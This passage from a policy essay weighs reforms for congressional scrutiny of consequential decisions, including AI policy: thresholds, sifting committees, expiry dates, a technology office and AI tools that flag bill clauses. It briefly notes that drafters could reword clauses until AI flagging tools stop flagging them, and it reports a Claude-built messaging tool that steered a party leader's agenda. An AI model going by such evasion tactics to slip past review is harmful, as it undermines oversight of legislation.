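The rule misses the defense agreements because it counts each one separately. Adding up related agreements would take them over the threshold, but someone would have to decide which ones are related. The rule would also miss Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. A voluntary system commits little money and weakens no existing restriction, even if it decides how the government judges the most dangerous models. Five senators demanded answers about the order's unclear standards in August 2026, according to *Warner,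 Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office.

Three cases are a weak test of the rule, particularly since it was written after they happened. A fair test would apply the rule to every federal AI decision over the next year and count the false alarms. The second condition is broad enough to catch minor corrections to export rules. If it led to 20 two-hour hearings a year, committees would need about 4,000 hours of staff work at the rate MacDonald cites, or two people working full time. That is affordable, but the hearings could still be a poor use of additional committee time if most of them concerned decisions that were already sound.

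Officials would also have a reason to argue that a notification law did not apply. Commerce maintained for months that its press release on the Diffusion Rule was not a rule. The law would need to cover any announcement with the same practical effect as a rule, and let GAO settle disputes in days instead of a year.

### A committee that sifts regulations

No formula can measure importance very well, so the House of Lords also relies on human judgment. Its Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee reads the regulations that ministers put before Parliament and reports the few that deserve the special attention of the House. A regulation may be reported because it is politically or legally important, or because ministers have explained it badly. Other peers can then spend their time on a short list instead of thousands of pages.

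This helps with scarce attention and takes fairly few resources, since the committee needs some expert staff but does not need every member to read everything. The committee cannot block or amend a regulation. The law that took Britain out of the EU gave committees in both houses a stronger role. They could recommend a vote on certain regulations that ministers had planned to make without one, and ministers usually agreed.

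The nearest American equivalent is the Congressional Review Act's category of "major" rules, on which GAO reports to the committees. The main test is an annual economic effect of $100 million, so an important rule with a small or uncertain cost may not qualify. Sifters could give more weight to the chance of irreversible harm.

Congress could extend the idea to bills. A nonpartisan office could publish a page on any clause added late that overrides state law, removes a right to appeal or cancels an existing safeguard. The Energy and Commerce Committee's guide gave the moratorium only one sentence, and an independent office would have had no reason to be so brief. But a better guide would not have changed the votes of the committee's Republicans who knew about the clause and voted to keep it.

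Sifting can also fail. Ministers can bring a regulation into force before the committee has reported, or put the important details in guidance that Parliament never receives. The committee also has to judge how much is at stake, and careful people disagree about that when it comes to AI. A committee that thought catastrophic risk far-fetched would leave it off the list, and the omission might reassure everyone else.

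### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes a law or power end on a set day unless legislators renew it. In the friction model, this shifts the burden of acting from the law's opponents to its supporters, who have to assemble a majority again to keep it. Without an expiry date, they could keep it by blocking any change.

Surveillance law shows that an expiration date can bring a large question to a vote. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including some of their messages with Americans. Before Congress renewed it in April 2024, the House voted on an amendment to require a warrant for searching those records for information about Americans. The amendment failed on a 212–212 tie. House leaders seem unlikely to have scheduled such a close vote if the law had not been about to expire.

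Congress can also avoid a review, as it did with the same law. When the deadline first approached in December 2023, Congress put a four-month extension in the annual defense bill. This avoidance is even clearer in spending, where deadlines have little force because Congress can fund a program after its authorization expires. In 2024, it provided more than $500 billion for such programs, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

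Texas pairs expiry dates for state agencies with a commission that reviews each agency, usually every twelve years, and recommends whether to keep it. Legislators have abolished or merged dozens of agencies under this system. The commission matters because it prepares the review before the deadline arrives.

Expiry dates suit AI better than most subjects because a rule written for one generation of models may fit the next one badly. The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws would last three years, which makes it easier to correct than a ten-year ban. But an expiry date can weaken scrutiny if legislators leave renewal until the last week, much as an approaching deadline weakened the European Parliament's bargaining position on the AI omnibus. Short expiry dates also make investment harder and give lobbyists a chance to weaken a safeguard at each renewal.

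### A technology office and AI tools

Van Hollen's plan included bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. The 1972 act that created the office is still in force, so Congress would need to fund it but not pass a new law to create it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for it in 2019, but the money was not in the final budget.

A revived Office of Technology Assessment would address Congress's lack of expertise, as GAO's technology team already does, but it could have more freedom to choose subjects. Under the 1972 act, a committee chair or the office's bipartisan board can request a study, and the director can start one in consultation with the board. A director worried about AI systems that design their successors would not have to wait for a chair's request. The office's past advice on air pollution shows that it can help members compare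 provisions, but there is no good estimate of how often its reports changed a law. Chairs can ignore a report as easily as they can ignore a witness, and a second office might duplicate GAO's work.

AI tools could help with long bills much sooner. A program could go through a thousand-page bill and mark each clause that overrides state law, limits review by courts or weakens a safeguard, with the page number so that staff can check it. Suppose a hypothetical bill has 1,000 clauses, ten of them consequential, and the program marks nine of those ten along with 5% of the rest. Staff would have about 59 clauses to read. At five minutes each, that takes roughly five hours, compared with 83 hours for the whole bill. But they would miss one consequential clause, and might be more confident than before that they had missed nothing.

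The Congressional Research Service's poor results with AI summaries do not settle whether AI could flag important clauses, because a summary has to be right throughout, while a flagged clause only has to be worth reading. Researchers could test the tools on past bills, ideally one from after the model's training data ends. The 2025 reconciliation bill would be a bad choice because the training data for current models probably includes news stories about the AI moratorium. Before the test, experts would have to agree on which clauses are important without seeing the model's output.

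The tools' findings will also depend on what staff ask for. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes Caucus Pulse, a program that an aide to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, built largely with Anthropic's Claude. It went through 114,647 social media posts in about six weeks, tracked factions among House Democrats and drafted lines for Jeffries to use against Republicans. After a former Anthropic researcher publicly warned about AI in September 2026, the program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". It also suggested that Jeffries not echo the researcher's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material.

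So a tool built for political messaging can steer members away from a large decision as efficiently as another tool might point one out. Drafters could also test their wording on the same tools and rewrite a clause until it was no longer flagged. A nonpartisan office that ran the tools and published the results would reduce the political steering, but probably not the rewriting to avoid flags.

### Which reforms have the best evidence?

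This ranking concerns how well the evidence supports each reform, which is different from how much good it might do.

| Rank | Reform | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice and hearings above a threshold | Feinstein's comparison of agency infractions; long use for arms sales | Compulsory hearings may work less well than chosen ones |
| 2 | Expiry dates | Votes on surveillance law; reviews in Texas | Congress often extends laws without reviewing them |
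| 3 | A committee for AI | Records of earlier select and joint committees | Results varied widely with the committee's powers |
| 4 | Sifting committees | Long use in the House of Lords | Little evidence on whether regulations improve |
| 5 | A technology office | Its earlier work for committees | GAO already does much of the work |
| 6 | Reading periods | Use in the House and some states | Eleven days did not alert Greene |
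| 7 | Single-subject rules | Long use in most states | Judges' politics can affect enforcement |
| 8 | AI tools | Few relevant tests | No good measure yet of what they miss |

Thresholds rank first, but only by a modest margin, because nobody has tested the threshold itself and hearings are the only reform supported by a large comparison. The order below the top three depends more on judgment. AI tools rank last because they are new, and a few months of testing could move them much higher.

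Which reforms Congress adopts may depend less on evidence than on how much control over the agenda party leaders would lose. A guaranteed separate vote or a reading period that no one could waive would reduce that control, and the leaders themselves would have to let the chamber vote on the change. House leaders set up both the task force and the party commission within two years, and neither reduced their control.
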